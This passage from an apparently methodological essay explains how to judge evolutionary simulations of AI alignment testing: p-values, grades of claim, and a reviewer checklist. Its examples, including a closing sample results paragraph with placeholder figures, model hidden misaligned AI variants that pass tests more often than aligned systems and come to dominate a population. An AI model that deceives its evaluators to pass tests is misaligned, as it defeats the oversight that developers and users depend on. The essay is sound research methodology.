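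P-values are sometimes useful. With exact copying and ρ = 0, the expected true value in Eicher's simplest model is zero for every value of β, so a tiny p-value from 5,000 runs at different values of β would probably mean that the program contains an error. When runs are few, a p-value can also show that chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference. Eicher's smallest p-values do this for the combined countermeasures, but an interval would do the same and also show the size of the effect.

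A p-value of this kind only compares one setting of the model with another. Another 5,000 runs would add no information about real AI systems, because they would use the same assumptions. Statistical tests are more informative when researchers compare simulated results with real observations, although White and colleagues warn that standard tests have pitfalls there too.

### Four grades of claim

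Simulations can support claims of different strengths, which need different evidence.

| Grade | Example of a claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Repeated testing can fill a population with hidden misaligned variants | One correct example |
| Conditional | In a large population with exact copying and pass rates of 99% and 95%, hidden variants that start at one for every 90 aligned systems reach parity with them in about 109 generations | A proof, or enough runs of a checked program, with all the assumptions stated |
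| Robust | Repeating a test does not remove an inherited flaw that the test misses, under a wide range of selection rules and population sizes | The same result across plausible inputs and alternative structures |
| Predictive | A particular test will miss 30% of flawed models after five more releases | Inputs measured in real systems, and a forecast that matches later measurements |

Showing that something is possible doesn't require realistic assumptions. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman cite models in which simple learning produces a signalling system. These models show that animals could develop alarm calls without complex mental states, but not that vervet monkeys did so. Similarly, the five-system example refutes the claim that human control over copying guarantees good AI systems, but it doesn't show how often that control would fail.

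A conditional claim needs more care because it has to state every condition that affects the result. Axelrod's runs supported the claim that the norm usually survives for 100 generations under one selection rule and one set of payoffs. Leaving out any of those conditions would make the claim false. Harris's theorem is also conditional, since it assumes η-locking and a finite maximum fitness.

Modellers who claim that a result is robust should report the cases where it fails as well as those where it holds. They can't try every possible structure, so the claim applies only to the range they tried.

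Predictions require evidence from outside the simulation. Servedio and colleagues explain that an experiment on such a prediction tests whether the model's assumptions hold in the real system. The model's mathematics is correct whatever the result. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman describe how the US Centers for Disease Control asked teams simulating polio to use a past outbreak. The teams could choose inputs that fitted the outbreak and then change one variable. An AI company could similarly set a simulation's inputs from its early releases and predict the pass rates of later ones. The forecast should also beat a simple alternative, such as assuming that nothing changes.

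Sometimes a decision is due before anyone can test a model. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman point out that early models of COVID-19 were often wrong, but governments could not wait for careful validation. They argue that a weak argument, properly understood, is better than none. For AI testing, this would mean presenting the result as conditional and naming the unmeasured inputs.

### Does a simulation only return its assumptions?

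Critics can object that the results of a simple model follow directly from the modeller's assumptions. If a modeller gives hidden misaligned variants the highest test scores and then selects on test scores, those variants will spread, and running the simulation reveals nothing new. Eicher calls one of the paper's own conclusions "relatively trivial", namely that deceptive models are less likely to emerge if evaluators are better at judging true value.

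The results of every simulation follow from its code, settings and random numbers. But people often fail to see what follows from assumptions they already accept. *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* proposes that evolutionary simulations are useful because they reveal consequences of their premises that aren't obvious.

One benefit of programming a simulation is that it exposes hidden assumptions, such as whether honest systems score lower than deceptive ones. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman add that verbal arguments about complex social processes also rely on assumptions, and that leaving them unwritten doesn't make them easier to test.

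A simulation can also give a time scale. "Hidden variants will eventually take over" could mean ten generations or ten thousand, and the difference matters to a developer who releases one model a year. But the time scale is only as accurate as the inputs, and the modeller still has to decide how long a generation lasts.

Models can also rule out verbal arguments. Servedio and colleagues describe research on stalk-eyed flies, whose females prefer males with long eyestalks. Some males carry an X chromosome that gets into more than half of their sperm, so they father few sons. Researchers proposed that long eyestalks indicated a Y chromosome that resists this effect, and that females benefited from choosing it. A mathematical model showed that choosy females would have lower fitness, so the preference would not evolve. The preference could evolve if long eyestalks were instead closely linked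 to a normal X chromosome, and researchers later found evidence of such a link.

The objection is right when a conclusion restates a setting. Eicher gives benign and deceptive beliefs the same average score, so finding that the test can't separate them is not a discovery. The objection is also right when someone presents an assumption as a finding about the world, because no simulation can show that its own assumptions are true. The reply is right when informed people could have accepted the assumptions and still expected a different result, as with Axelrod's larger reward for cheating. A modeller can test this by asking colleagues to read the assumptions and write down predictions before the runs. If everyone predicts the result correctly, the simulation has probably added little.

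### A checklist for reviewers

- Does the program reproduce at least one result that someone has calculated independently?
- Do the authors report runs without selection and runs without mutation?
- Did they run the simulation long enough to see whether the result lasts?
- Which inputs did they vary, over what ranges, and where does the conclusion reverse?
- Does the result survive a different selection rule or a different kind of test error?
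- Do they give the size of each effect and explain why that size matters?
- Could a reader rebuild the program from the description, and are the code, settings and seeds public?
- Is the main claim possible, conditional, robust or predictive, and do the authors have the evidence for that grade?

The claim that alignment testing causes deceptive AI systems to take over (p < 0.001) would misreport a sound simulation. The following paragraph makes a conditional claim instead. Its figures are placeholders for the results of actual runs, calculated from standard formulas for the probability of fixation.

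> The simulation tested whether a small advantage in pass rate lets a rare hidden misaligned variant take over a population. Each run started with 297 aligned systems, which had a pass rate of 95%, and 3 hidden misaligned variants, which had a pass rate of 99%. The program filled each place in the next generation with an exact copy of a parent, drawn at random with probability proportional to its pass rate, and repeated this until only one type remained. The hidden variants took over in 22% of 10,000 runs (95% interval: 21% to 23%) and died out in the rest. They took over in 12% of runs when their pass rate was 97%, and in 1% when it was 95%, as expected from chance alone. Replacing one system at a time instead of a whole generation roughly halved the 22% takeover rate. Under these rules, a small advantage makes a takeover much more likely, but a rare variant still usually dies out. The pass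 rates are assumptions, not measurements of real AI models, so the results do not show how likely a takeover is in practice. The supplement contains the code, settings and random seeds.
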